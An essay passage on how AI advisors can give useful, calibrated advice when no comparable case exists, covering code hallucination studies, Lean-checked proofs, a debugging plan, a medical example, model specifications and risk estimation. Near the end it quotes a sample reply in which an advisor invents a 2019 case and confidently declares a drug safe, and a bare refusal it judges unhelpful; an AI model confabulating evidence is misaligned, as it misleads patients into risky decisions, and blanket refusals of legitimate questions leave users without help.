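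A checker can easily mistake a real package name for an invented one. A Python package can have one name for installation and another for use in code, and earlier versions of Churilov's work counted some correct names of the second kind as invented. Correcting this and other errors lowered every model's measured rate of invented names by about a fifth.

### Rare functions and changed ones

Models also make more mistakes about functions that few people use. *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation* (Jain, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) tested models on 622 tasks that each needed one function from Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud services. GPT-4o called a real function with permitted inputs 94% of the time when the required function appeared more than 100 times in a large public collection of code, 79% when it appeared 11 to 100 times, and 39% when it appeared ten times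 or fewer. This fits the theory that models make more errors about facts that appear rarely in their training data.

When StarCoder2-3B, a small model, was given the specification of the correct function, its share of valid calls rose from 42% to 87%. But when the search returned the wrong documentation half the time, its share of valid calls to common functions fell from 84% to 67%. Jain and colleagues therefore suggest looking up the function's name in an index first and fetching documentation only if the name isn't there.

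That check would miss most of the mistakes that newer models make. *LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov et al., 2026) tested 13 models on 29 versions of three popular Python libraries. Each new generation of GPT invented fewer functions, and most of the remaining errors involved real functions that were wrong for the task. GPT-5.5 averaged 92.3 out of 100 on functions that had stayed the same across versions and 86.1 on those that had changed. Telling the models which version the user had did not improve their accuracy. The wrong code often runs and passes automatic checks, so neither the user nor the model has an obvious reason to look anything up.

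Cipollone and colleagues tested the models without tools or extended reasoning, on libraries that millions of people use. The improvement may not carry over to rare libraries. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *To See is Not to Master*, used two recent libraries that their models had probably never seen, and supplied full specifications of every function each task required. On one of the two tests, DeepSeek-V3 solved 39% of the tasks with the specifications and 30% without them. The models left out necessary functions or called functions incorrectly, for example by passing an ordinary list to a function that accepts only the library's own arrays.

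Li and colleagues got a larger improvement by running the code. Their system saved code that worked, wrote notes on code that failed, and gave the relevant notes to the model with later tasks. This raised the share of tasks solved by an average of 18 percentage points over retrieval methods alone. The models in both studies are weaker than current ones, but the advantage of running code should remain, because running an unfamiliar library reveals behaviour that its documentation leaves out.

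### Testing instead of precedent

A programmer with no comparable case can often find out within a minute whether the advice was right, while a doctor may have to wait months and a lawyer may have to wait for a judge to rule. If a function exists and returns the correct result on a good set of tests, it matters little that nobody has used it this way before.

Mathematics provided the strongest example in autumn 2026. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal model on 6 October, covering 372 mathematical problems. Nobody had solved these problems before, so the model had no earlier solution to follow. Readers can still trust many of the results, because about 45% of the papers came with code for Lean, a program that checks proofs. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows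 from the definitions and from results already proved, regardless of who wrote it or how confident they were.

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. A sign error had broken the argument in one of them and a construction that the other two depended on. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a mathematics blog post, notes that none of the three had come with Lean code.

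The post also explains what a successful check leaves open. Lean checks that a proof establishes the statement written in the code, but a person still has to check that this is the statement they care about. Suppose someone writes Fermat's Last Theorem as

aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3

This statement looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean will accept the statement as well-formed but reject any attempt to prove it. A true statement that is weaker than the intended one is harder to notice, because Lean will accept its proof. For about 38 of the roughly 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper offers a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but its Lean code checks only a corollary, not the main result. OpenAI had not said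 that the code covered more.

### When a test doesn't help

Ordinary software has the same weakness. In another of Li and colleagues' examples, a model had to write code that rescaled each row of a table to a given average. The code divided by the row's sum instead of its average. If a row's four numbers averaged 5 and the target was 10, it would multiply them by 10/20 instead of 10/5 and produce an average of 2.5. The code ran without an error message, and only a test that compared the new averages with the target exposed the mistake. An advisor that proposes code should therefore also propose a test of the result, preferably on a small example that the user can work out by hand.

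A test also has to be practical to run. When Anthropic produced a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, it asked the blog's author to look at the 13 million lines of code. The author's computer ran out of memory, and the author declined to vouch for the proof until Anthropic lent a machine large enough to check it. An advisor that has not run its own code should say so, because users may assume it has.

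Some tests are dangerous to run. The same author ran Anthropic's code in a sandbox, an isolated environment, because AI-written code could in theory delete files. Installing a package to find out whether it exists can run an attacker's code. A successful installation also proves little, since *Names Can Hurt* (2026) reports that half of the names that small models invented already belonged to low-quality or lookalike packages on PyPI. It is safer to read the package's page first and check who publishes it, how old it is and whether the library's official documentation mentions it.

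If a user asks for a command to clear a full disk, testing the wrong command could delete files the user needs, so the advisor can first offer a version that only lists what it would delete. A repair to a live machine may not allow a safe trial like this. Changing a setting on a running pump could damage the pump before anyone learns that the setting was wrong, and a short test can't show whether a replacement bearing will last ten years. For such questions, the advisor is in much the same position as a doctor, and the general preference for reversible steps applies.

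### A service that freezes once a day

Take the developer whose web service has frozen once a day since a database driver upgrade on machines with a new processor. The driver is the software through which the service communicates with its database. The service keeps a fixed number of connections to the database open. Each request borrows a connection, sends a query through the driver, waits for the reply and gives the connection back. An advisor could begin like this:

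> I searched the driver's bug tracker, its release notes and the web for freezes with your driver version and processor, and found no matching report. The suggestions below are based on how such services work, not on a known case. The service could freeze if requests don't return their connections, if the driver waits for a reply on a connection that the network has already dropped, or if two parts of the program are waiting for each other. If you moved from Intel to ARM processors, the last possibility is worth taking seriously, because timing bugs that stay hidden on Intel chips can appear on ARM chips. I suggest starting with the checks that change nothing and stopping when one gives a clear answer.

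It could then list the checks, with the cheapest and safest first:

| Check | Cost and risk | What the result would show |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the times of the freezes with traffic and scheduled jobs | Minutes, and it changes nothing | The same time every day suggests a scheduled job. A freeze after a quiet period suggests dropped connections. Earlier freezes on busy days suggest connections that requests never give back. |
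| At the next freeze, record what each part of the program is doing before restarting it | About a minute of extra downtime | If every request is waiting for a free connection, something is holding on to them. If requests are waiting for replies while the database is idle, the network probably dropped the connections. If two parts are waiting for each other, the fault is in the program's timing. |
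| On spare machines with test data, run the old and new drivers on the old and new processors | Several days, but users notice nothing | The pattern of freezes separates the driver from the processor. |
| Put the old driver back on one live machine | Easy to undo, but a mistake would affect some users | If only that machine stops freezing, the new driver is at least part of the cause. |
| Change the database's settings or the machines' built-in software | Hard to undo, and it could stop the whole service | Try this only if earlier results point to it, with a backup and the agreement of whoever runs the machines. |

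The test on spare machines has four combinations of old and new driver and processor. If the new driver freezes on both processors, the driver is the likely cause. If both drivers freeze on the new processor only, the developer should look at the processor and at how the service's own code behaves on it. A freeze only when both are new would point to the combination, which might also explain why nobody else has reported it. If none of the four freezes, the spare machines probably lack something that the live ones have, such as their firewall or real traffic.

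The developer shouldn't stop the test after one day without a freeze. If freezes happen at random and average one a day, a faulty machine still has a 37% chance (e⁻¹) of running for a day without one and about a 5% chance (e⁻³) of running for three. Sending test requests ten times as fast would shorten the wait if the fault depends on the number of requests, but it could hide a fault that appears only when connections are idle.

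Once the developer finds the cause, the advisor can help write a public bug report with the driver version, the processor and the record from the freeze. The next person with this fault will then have a comparable case.

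## Whether to answer, ask for more, or decline

When an advisor finds no comparable case, declining looks like the careful choice. The argument for it is short:

1. Sound advice needs comparable cases.
2. This user has none.
3. So nobody can give this user sound advice.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to find fault with a premise. Usually both are doubtful.

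### Does sound advice need comparable cases?

Known mechanisms can help an advisor answer when there are no records of comparable cases. In the woman with Wilson disease and tuberous sclerosis, a scarred liver may let an mTOR inhibitor such as everolimus build up. Carbamazepine, which she takes for her seizures, lowers the level of everolimus by making the liver produce more of the enzymes that break it down. An advisor can warn her about both effects even if it knows of no earlier patient like her, because researchers learned about them from people who had at most one of the two diseases.

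General rules also apply to cases that nobody has seen before. Neurologists advise against suddenly stopping a seizure drug, whatever other diseases the patient has. An electrician can calculate the required cable thickness from the current, even if nobody has wired a workshop like this one. When a case is a new combination, its parts have their own precedents. In the tenant's case, these are the rulings on satellite dishes and on rooftop solar panels.

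Sometimes an advisor doesn't even need to know what will happen. The woman's liver would push the level of everolimus up and carbamazepine would push it down, and nobody knows which effect would be stronger. If she and her doctor decide to try the drug, they could start in one of two ways:

| Start | Level turns out too high | Level turns out right | Level turns out too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual dose, no early blood test | She has side effects before anyone knows why | The drug works | The drug fails and nobody knows why |
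| Low dose, early blood test | The doctor sees it and lowers the dose | The drug takes a little longer to work | The doctor sees it and raises the dose |

The low dose with an early test is slightly worse in one column and much better in the other two, so an advisor can suggest it without a forecast. But this protects her only against the outcomes in the table. If everolimus interfered with her copper treatment, testing her everolimus level wouldn't reveal it, so her doctor would also have to monitor her copper and liver results.

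Reasoning from mechanisms has a poor record in some areas. In the 1980s, doctors gave drugs such as flecainide to people who had survived a heart attack. Irregular heartbeats predicted sudden death and the drugs suppressed them, so doctors expected these patients to live longer. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then found that more patients died on the drugs than on a placebo.

The premise therefore roughly holds for forecasts but not for advice. Without comparable cases, an advisor usually can't reliably predict how a treatment will turn out, but it can still say which risks to check and what to do first. If Devanesan is right that no credence is rational when two drugs interact in an unknown way, the advisor shouldn't give the woman a probability. The case for an early blood test would still hold because it doesn't depend on a probability.

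### Are there really no comparable cases?

All the advisor knows is that its search found nothing. How much this proves depends on the search. If q is the probability, before searching, that someone has recorded a comparable case, and s is the chance that the search would find the record, then after a failed search the probability is

q(1 − s) / (1 − qs)

Selvaraj and colleagues found 28 of their 37 lymphoma patients in the journals, so 75% is a reasonable value for s if an advisor searches only journals. It is probably a little high, since they couldn't count patients whom both kinds of source missed. If q is 50%, a failed search lowers it to 20%. A second failed search with the same s lowers q to about 6%, but only if that search misses different records. Repeating the first search with the same words would lower q by almost nothing.

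A model without a search tool has much weaker evidence that no comparable case exists. Suppose it would recall a rare published case only one time in five. Recalling nothing then lowers the probability that one exists only from 50% to 44%, so the model should say that it doesn't know of a case and hasn't searched for one.

### When the argument succeeds

An AI advisor should decline to answer some questions. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), the public document that describes how its models should behave, gives the example of a user who asks for the MD5 hash of a word. An MD5 hash is a string of 32 characters that a program computes from the text. The hash of "hello" appears on many web pages, so the model should give it, and OpenAI treats even a small hedge as a minor fault. The model hasn't memorised the hash of "gremlin", so it should say that it isn't sure and recommend a program that computes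 hashes. Giving a wrong hash violates the guidance even if the model says "I believe", and omitting the hedge makes the violation worse.

Declining is right when the advisor has no mechanism or rule it can apply reliably and similar cases don't help predict this one. For example, knowing a million other hashes doesn't help predict the hash of "gremlin", because a tiny change in the text produces an unrelated result. Few practical questions are like this as a whole, but parts of them can be. For example, an advisor has no basis for telling the woman her chance of liver failure over ten years on everolimus.

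The owner of the thirty-year-old pump might ask how fast the new controller can safely run it. If the manufacturer's plate is missing, the advisor should refuse to give a number, because it would be guessing, and a wrong guess could wreck the pump or injure someone. A bare refusal might leave the owner to pick a number, so the advisor can suggest asking the manufacturer for its records, having an engineer inspect the pump, and meanwhile running it only at speeds it has already handled without trouble.

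Developers may also restrict medical or legal advice because the law regulates it, but that reason for declining doesn't depend on whether comparable cases exist.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask for

In the version of the Model Spec dated 27 October 2025, OpenAI ranks the possible outcomes of a question from best to worst:

1. a confident right answer
2. a hedged right answer
3. no answer
4. a hedged wrong answer
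5. a confident wrong answer

OpenAI adds that this is no reason to hide uncertainty. Its rule of thumb is to mention uncertainty whenever it would, or should, affect what the user does, and to be more explicit when the uncertainty is greater or a mistake would do more harm. The woman needs to hear that nobody has reported on everolimus in someone with both diseases, because that could change whether she takes the drug. The model can leave out that estimates of how common Wilson disease is differ sixfold, since that wouldn't affect her decision.

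Under the Spec, a model that lacks information should first look for it, for example by searching the web, and ask the user only if that fails. It can state an assumption for the user to correct, or take a conservative step that avoids irreversible harm. It should attempt an answer and say what would improve it, unless the task is too unclear or the consequences of a wrong assumption would be too serious.

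In one of OpenAI's examples, a user sends a blurry photograph of a pill bottle and asks what the pill is for. OpenAI favors telling the user that the label is unreadable and asking for the name, over replying "I can't answer that" or guessing that the pill is ibuprofen. That user can solve the problem by reading the label, but no question to the woman will produce an earlier patient to compare her with. An advisor therefore has to know whether it lacks facts about the user or comparable cases, since asking the user can supply only the facts. Even then, a question is worth asking only if different answers would lead to different advice.

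OpenAI has revised the Spec several times since October 2025. An August 2026 update added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how models should treat false or unsupported premises, according to the company's *Model Release Notes*. Users with unusual problems can easily introduce such a premise. If the woman asks, "How do people with both diseases usually do on everolimus?", she assumes that such people exist and that somebody has followed them. The advisor should correct this assumption first.

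A larger revision followed on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. The new version's five core values include human agency as well as honesty and transparency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty and transparency includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty, and human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

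Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new text similar to an older one in philosophy and in practice, so the 2025 ranking is probably still a fair guide to what OpenAI wants. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. That is a serious weakness for an advisor without comparable cases, because the questions it gets are mostly hard.

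The constitution Anthropic published for its model Claude in January 2026 says Claude should express neither more nor less confidence than it has. It describes deliberately vague answers given to avoid controversy or placate people as epistemic cowardice. It also says an unhelpful answer is not automatically safe.

The two companies would agree on most of what the woman should hear. Neither wants an invented reassurance or a flat refusal. OpenAI, too, discourages vague answers. When a user asks why one company wants to buy another, OpenAI's preferred reply gives the reported reasons, offers another as a possibility, and notes that neither the buyer nor the target has confirmed anything. OpenAI marks down a reply that states a motive as fact, and also one that says only that the answer is speculative and hard to know.

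They differ more on lucky guesses. Suppose an advisor tells the woman, without evidence, that everolimus is safe for her, and she takes it without trouble. By OpenAI's ranking this is a confident right answer, the best outcome. By Anthropic's standard of calibration the advisor failed, because it had no evidence to justify its confidence. Anthropic's standard is more useful for an unprecedented case, because an advisor can compare its confidence with its evidence before it replies, when nobody can yet know which answers are right. An advisor can also apply OpenAI's rule of thumb about mentioning uncertainty before it replies, so this is an objection to the ranking, not the whole Spec.

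OpenAI ranks declining to answer above giving any wrong answer, while Anthropic insists that declining has a downside. These positions are compatible, because declining can have a downside and still be the better choice. Neither company says how large the downside is, so an advisor that is 60% sure can't determine from their documents whether to answer.

Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's Spec as a set of principles and rules of action, and Claude's constitution as centred on character and virtue. Rules are easier to check, but they only cover the kinds of case that somebody foresaw. Judgment can cover unforeseen cases, though a user can't easily predict the result. Neither document is evidence of how models behave, and Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI concedes its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec.

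### How sure is sure enough?

Kalai and colleagues propose a scoring rule that gives an exact threshold. A right answer earns 1 point, no answer earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a confidence level stated in the question. If a model has probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

The denominator is positive, so the score is above zero only when p is greater than t. A model that wants the best score should answer when its confidence is above t and abstain when it is below. Here is what a model with 60% confidence can expect:

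| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score for answering at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | +0.2 |
| 75% | 3 | −0.6 |
| 90% | 9 | −3 |
| 99% | 99 | −39 |

At a threshold of 90%, for example, a model with a 60% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 9 = −3. The scoring of the radiology test RadLE 2.0 implies a threshold of 50%.

The rule works only if the model's confidence is accurate. A model that is 95% confident expects to gain half a point per answer at the 90% threshold. If it is right only 60% of the time on such questions, it will keep answering and lose an average of 3 points per answer. The 12 models that Omar and colleagues tested were almost as confident when they were wrong as when they were right, and a model is likely to be especially overconfident in an unfamiliar case.

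The rule also allows only a complete answer or none, as an exam does. Allowing hedged answers changes the thresholds. OpenAI's ranking orders five outcomes but doesn't specify how much better each is than the next, so the numbers below are only illustrations. Both columns follow the ranking.

| Outcome | Ordinary question | Dangerous question |
|---|---|---|
| Confident and right | 1 | 1 |
| Hedged and right | 0.8 | 0.8 |
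| No answer | 0 | 0 |
| Hedged and wrong | −1 | −4 |
| Confident and wrong | −3 | −9 |

On the ordinary question, a model does best to stay silent below about 56% confidence, hedge from there to about 91%, and answer without a hedge above that. On the dangerous question, it should stay silent below about 83% and hedge from there to about 96%. A model that is 60% sure should hedge its answer to the ordinary question and not answer the dangerous one, although OpenAI's ranking is the same for both. If users ignore the hedge, a hedged wrong answer does as much damage as a confident one.

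An advisor can also answer part of a question. Suppose it is 99% sure that doctors use everolimus for tuberous sclerosis, 98% sure that the liver breaks the drug down, and 60% sure that the woman could take it safely. At the 90% threshold, the expected scores for these claims are 0.9, 0.8 and −3. Making only the first two claims scores 1.7, compared with −1.3 for making all three and 0 for saying nothing. An all-or-nothing rule would therefore withhold two claims that she can use.

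Asking the user a question can also help. Suppose the 60% is an average over two equally common kinds of patient. The advisor would be 95% sure that the drug is safe for patients with good liver results, but only 25% sure for those with poor results. If it asks for the results first and answers only when they are good, it earns 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 points on average. This is better than answering at once or staying silent, as long as the question is little trouble for the user.

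A further difficulty is that the rule scores statements, whereas users have to act. If acting on a suggestion gains b when it is right and loses c when it is wrong, it is worth trying when

p > c/(b + c)

The developer whose service freezes once a day might save nine hours of work if putting the old driver back on one machine reveals the cause, and waste one hour if it doesn't. The test is therefore worth suggesting if the chance that the driver is to blame is above 1/(9 + 1), or 10%. An advisor that is only 30% sure the driver is to blame shouldn't say that it is, but the test is still a good suggestion because it would save 0.3 × 9 − 0.7 × 1 = 2 hours on average. If the same test could corrupt the company's only copy of its data, the potential loss would be enormous and 30% would be far too low to justify suggesting it.

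When there are no comparable cases, the advisor often can't raise p because the evidence doesn't exist, but it can often lower c by suggesting a reversible first step.

### A full reply to the woman with two diseases

Suppose the woman describes her history and asks whether she can safely take an mTOR inhibitor. The advisor searches, and could reply like this:

> I don't know whether an mTOR inhibitor would be safe for you, and I doubt that anyone does yet. I searched PubMed and Web of Science for people with both Wilson disease and tuberous sclerosis and found one patient, who did not take this kind of drug. There may be other, unpublished cases. Doctors use the mTOR inhibitor everolimus to treat tuberous sclerosis. The liver breaks it down, so scarring could raise its level in your blood, but carbamazepine speeds up the breakdown and could lower the level. I can't tell which effect would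 be stronger in you, and I found nothing on what everolimus does to copper in people with Wilson disease. The nearest cases are people with tuberous sclerosis who took everolimus in trials. It helped many of them, but as far as I know most had healthy livers and none took penicillamine. Penicillamine and everolimus can each lower blood counts, so the two together might lower them more. This answer is not a reason to start, stop or change any medicine, especially carbamazepine, since your seizures came back both times you tried to stop it. I suggest asking your neurologist whether you need an mTOR inhibitor at all now. If you do, your neurologist and liver specialist should agree on a starting dose and dates for early blood tests before you take the first tablet. Has a doctor already suggested the drug, and for which symptom? If you have recent liver results, I can help you prepare questions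 about them.

Each part has a job:

| Part of the reply | Why it is there |
|---|---|
| "I don't know whether…" | It answers her question at once, so she can't mistake the facts that follow for a yes. |
| The two indexes and what they contained | Her doctor can see where to look next. |
| What is well established | These are the claims with good support, and her doctors can check each of them. |
| Which effect is stronger, and copper | She learns exactly what is unknown, which is more useful than a general warning that the matter is complicated. |
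| The people in the trials | The advisor names the nearest cases and the differences most likely to matter, which are her liver and her copper treatment. |
| The next step | It is sensible whichever effect is stronger, and it guards against the most likely serious mistake, which is stopping carbamazepine to make room for the new drug. |
| The questions at the end | Her answers could change the advice. If no doctor has suggested the drug, she may not need to decide anything. |

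The only patient the search found is the woman herself, whose history Xia and colleagues published. She therefore can't learn anything new about everolimus from their report.

The reply makes about a dozen factual claims, and a model writing from memory could get the pharmacology wrong while sounding just as careful. The advisor should check the claims about drugs against the official prescribing information and link to it. The reply is also long, and a frightened reader may remember only the first sentence, though that sentence does no harm by itself.

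An overconfident advisor might write this instead:

> Yes, everolimus is safe for you. It is an established treatment for tuberous sclerosis, and people with Wilson disease tolerate it well. In a case published in 2019, a woman with both conditions took it for two years without liver problems. You can start at the standard dose.

The 2019 case is a confabulated analogy. The advisor is right that everolimus is an established treatment, which makes the rest easier to believe. The woman has no reason to mention her liver or carbamazepine to anyone, because the advisor has told her that another patient took the risk and was fine.

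A refusal avoids that danger:

> I'm sorry, but I can't give medical advice. Everyone's situation is different, so please speak to a qualified healthcare professional.

Of the last two replies, the refusal is better, because it can't lead her to take a harmful dose. But she learns nothing new from it. Her neurologist may never have treated Wilson disease, and her liver specialist may never have prescribed everolimus with carbamazepine. With the full reply, she can ask both doctors at her appointment about the interaction that each might have missed.

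## Stating how sure the advice is

After reading the full reply, the woman with two diseases might ask, "How likely is everolimus to harm me?" To use the answer, she needs more than a single percentage for the probability of harm. She also needs to know how much evidence that percentage rests on and how often the advisor is right about such questions.

### What "50%" can mean

An advisor may put a patient's risk at 50% because it has strong evidence about the drug or because it has no evidence either way. If a drug has seriously harmed 5,000 of 10,000 similar patients, the next patient's risk is about 50%, and one more result would hardly change that figure. Now suppose the advisor finds no record of anyone like the woman taking everolimus, and puts her risk at 50% because it has no reason to favour either outcome. By a standard rule explained below, a single case of harm in a similar patient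 would raise that figure to 67%.

The difference affects what a patient should do next. Waiting for more evidence could change the woman's decision, but the other patient would learn almost nothing from one more result.

A model can misread a study or invent one, so even a figure attributed to a study of 10,000 patients may be misreported. If a model reports such figures correctly 70% of the time, the user should allow a 30% chance that the study gives a different figure. Developers have to measure this risk by testing the model on similar questions. Asking the model how sure it is may not help, as Omar and colleagues found. The advisor can at least name the study so that the user can check the figure.

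In their writing standards, US intelligence agencies tell analysts not to state the likelihood of an event and their confidence in that judgment in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two.

### Estimating a risk from few cases or none

If a registry listed 30 people with both diseases who took everolimus, and none of them came to serious harm, the true risk could still be above zero. Even if the drug seriously harmed one person in 20, there would be about a 21% chance that all 30 escaped serious harm.

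Statisticians therefore calculate how high the risk could be before such a result became very surprising. If each person's risk is p, the chance that all 30 escape harm is (1 − p)³⁰. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 9.5%

A quick approximation is 3 divided by the number of cases, which gives 3/30, or 10%.

For a single estimate, the advisor could use a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. It treats every possible risk from 0 to 100% as equally plausible before any cases come in. After h harmed people among n, the estimate for the next person is

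(h + 1) / (n + 2)

With no harm in 30 cases, this gives 1/32, or about 3%. The two results are compatible, so an advisor could tell the woman that the risk is probably a few percent, but that 30 cases can't rule out a risk of nearly 10%.

| Similar cases, none with harm | Laplace's estimate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100% |
| 1 | 33% | 95% |
| 3 | 20% | 63% |
| 10 | 8% | 26% |
| 30 | 3% | 9.5% |
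| 300 | 0.3% | 1% |

One good outcome is weak evidence that a treatment is safe. The man with multiple sclerosis and no colon had no stomach trouble on dimethyl fumarate, but by this standard the next such patient's risk of it could still be as high as 95%.

With no cases at all, the upper bound is 100%, which rules nothing out. Laplace's rule still gives 50%, but that number comes entirely from the formula. It also depends on how the advisor describes the outcomes. If the advisor splits "no harm" into "the drug helps" and "nothing changes", the three-outcome version of the rule puts the risk of harm at 33%, without any new evidence. This supports Devanesan's view that no probability is rational in such a case. An advisor with no cases should say it has no data and leave out the 50%.

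The formulas also assume that good and bad outcomes are equally likely to enter the record. A registry that enrols every patient comes close to meeting this assumption, but published case reports often don't, because doctors tend to write up results that surprised them.

Usually an advisor has no exact matches but a few near ones. Suppose it finds four people with tuberous sclerosis and scarred livers who took everolimus, and one of them came to serious harm. (All the figures in this example are invented.) The observed rate is 25%, but one more or one fewer harmed patient would have made it 50% or 0%. The advisor can steady the estimate by borrowing from a wider group. If 10% of all tuberous sclerosis patients on the drug come to serious harm, it could count that knowledge as 2 harmed patients among 20 and add the four near cases:

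(2 + 1) / (20 + 4) = 3/24 = 12.5%

The advisor could also borrow from people with scarred livers who took everolimus for other reasons. If 30% of them came to harm, the sum becomes

(6 + 1) / (20 + 4) = 7/24 ≈ 29%

Both calculations use the same four near cases, so the estimate more than doubles only because the wider group changes. This is the reference class problem again, and arithmetic can't settle which group to use. Counting the wider group as 20 patients is also a judgment. A trial may have enrolled hundreds, but those patients count for less because they differ from the woman. If the advisor counted the tuberous sclerosis group as 100 patients, the first estimate would fall from 12.5% to about 11%.

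The advisor should therefore report both figures and the choice behind them. It could tell her that the risk is about 13% if she responds like most people with tuberous sclerosis, and about 29% if her liver matters more. The choice would matter less with more near cases. With 10 harmed patients among 40 near cases, the two estimates would be 20% and 27%.

### One number or a range

The invented example shows why reporting a range can be more honest than reporting a single number. An advisor that reported only 12.5% would leave out an equally defensible estimate more than twice as high. Chance adds further uncertainty. If the borrowed patients count as real ones, the 95% range is about 3% to 28% for the lower estimate and about 13% to 48% for the higher one.

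Bayesians, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief and revise them as evidence arrives, reasonably reply that the woman still has to decide whether to take the drug. If she would accept a risk of up to 20%, a range from 13% to 29% doesn't settle the choice. If she still considers the two groups equally good guides after seeing the four near cases, she should average the estimates to get 21% and decline the drug. Bayesians can also record how much evidence they have without using a range, for example by stating that an estimate is based on the equivalent of 24 patients.

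This is sound advice for someone who has to decide today with no further information. But an advisor doesn't know what risk the woman would accept, or what her doctors could still find out. Both estimates are low enough if she would accept a 40% risk, and too high if she would accept only 5%. If her limit falls between the two estimates, she needs to know which group she resembles more, and liver tests could help show that. If she were told only the 21% figure, she wouldn't see why the tests are worth doing.

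The range is therefore the better first answer, as long as the advisor explains what would put her near either end. A range without reasons can be as evasive as a refusal, since a model could always answer "between 0 and 100%" and never be wrong. If she then asks for one number, the advisor can give the average and explain how it calculated it.

### Words or percentages

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec tells models to express uncertainty in conversational language and to avoid percentages and confidence intervals unless a user or developer asks for them. A model with no leading guess can say "I don't know", and one whose guess could easily be wrong can say "I think" or "It might be". If the reason for the doubt matters, the model can state it, as in "If my sources are correct".

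The rule is about the model's own uncertainty, so an advisor can still report that a drug harmed one patient in four. For quantities that a model isn't sure of, OpenAI recommends round numbers and allows ranges. For example, a model may answer "100-150" but not "127" when asked how many species of large animals died out in the last ice age. A number would also be a natural answer to the woman's question, "How likely is it?"

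A good reason to discourage a model from volunteering that it is "83% sure" is that the percentage looks like a measurement but is only the model's own estimate. But vague words have problems too. *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (2024) reports an experiment in which 94 people put numbers on 14 expressions of uncertainty. The expressions were applied to statements nobody could verify, so that participants' knowledge of the facts wouldn't affect the numbers. As a group, people gave higher numbers to more confident expressions, but individuals can still differ widely over the same word, so "unlikely" may mean 10% to one user and 30% to another.

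Models also differ in how they use words like "probably". According to *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), they mostly rank these words in the same order as people do, but a few convert between words and numbers no more coherently than chance. Asking the models to explain their numbers made each one more consistent but increased the differences between them. A user who switches advisors therefore can't assume that "probably" means the same thing.

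Some professions solve this problem by agreeing on what their words mean. American tax lawyers write opinions on whether a client's tax position would hold up if the authorities challenged it, often when no court has ruled on a similar transaction. They use a graded scale:

| Wording of the opinion | Approximate chance of success | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| "Will" | 90 to 95% or more | Lawyers' convention |
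| "Should" | 70 to 75% or more | Lawyers' convention |
| "More likely than not" | More than 50% | Treasury regulations |
| "Substantial authority" | About 40% | Lawyers' convention |

A lawyer chooses among these levels by weighing statutes, rulings and arguments, since there may be no similar cases to count. The lawyer must disregard the chance that the client won't be audited. The scale shows that an expert can give a graded judgment about an unprecedented case without presenting it as a measured frequency.

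Terms such as "should" work in tax opinions because lawyers and their clients know the scale, and because the level of an opinion can affect whether the client pays a penalty. Chatbot users have no such scale. If an advisor writes that a claim "should succeed", a tax lawyer may take that to mean about a 75% chance, while a tenant may take it as a promise. Even official scales differ. "Likely" means 55 to 80% to US intelligence analysts but at least 66% to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research.

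An advisor that uses a word like "likely" should therefore explain once what it means, for example "about two chances in three". OpenAI's rule is only a default that context can override, so a request for a formal legal assessment could justify giving a number. If the advisor has counts, it should give them, as in "one of the four people I found", so that the user knows both the rate and how little evidence there is.

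### How readers respond to stated doubt

Models seldom expressed doubt at first, so researchers had little to study. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that only 5% of answers from models tested in 2023 expressed certainty or uncertainty by default. The share rose to 16% when researchers asked for step-by-step reasoning, and to 65% when they explicitly asked models to say how sure they were.

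In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when an AI expresses doubt. They gave 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants also saw answers from an AI search engine, which was right on four questions and wrong on four. In two groups, half the AI's answers began by expressing doubt, in the first person for one group and in impersonal wording for the other.

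| What participants saw | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI answers with no doubt expressed | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| "It's not clear, but…" on half the answers | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| "I'm not sure, but…" on half the answers | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| No AI | – | 74.2% |

Only the first-person wording had a statistically significant effect on agreement and accuracy. It also made people less willing to use the system again, which gives a company a commercial reason to leave it out.

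The gain in accuracy is less impressive than it looks. Kim and colleagues chose at random which answers would express doubt, so the wording carried no information about which ones were wrong. In the first-person group, people were about equally accurate on answers that expressed doubt and answers that didn't. The wording seems to have worked as a general warning about an AI that was wrong half the time. People with no AI did just as well. If the AI had been right nine times in ten, the same loss of trust could have lowered accuracy.

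Stated doubt is more useful when it follows the model's actual confidence. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared the confidence in models' internal probabilities with readers' confidence in the same answers. They tested GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o with 301 participants. When one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, the model's internal confidence was higher for the right one about 75 to 78% of the time. Readers who saw only the model's usual explanation were more confident in the right one 59 to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' usual explanations therefore left out useful information about which answers were likely to be wrong.

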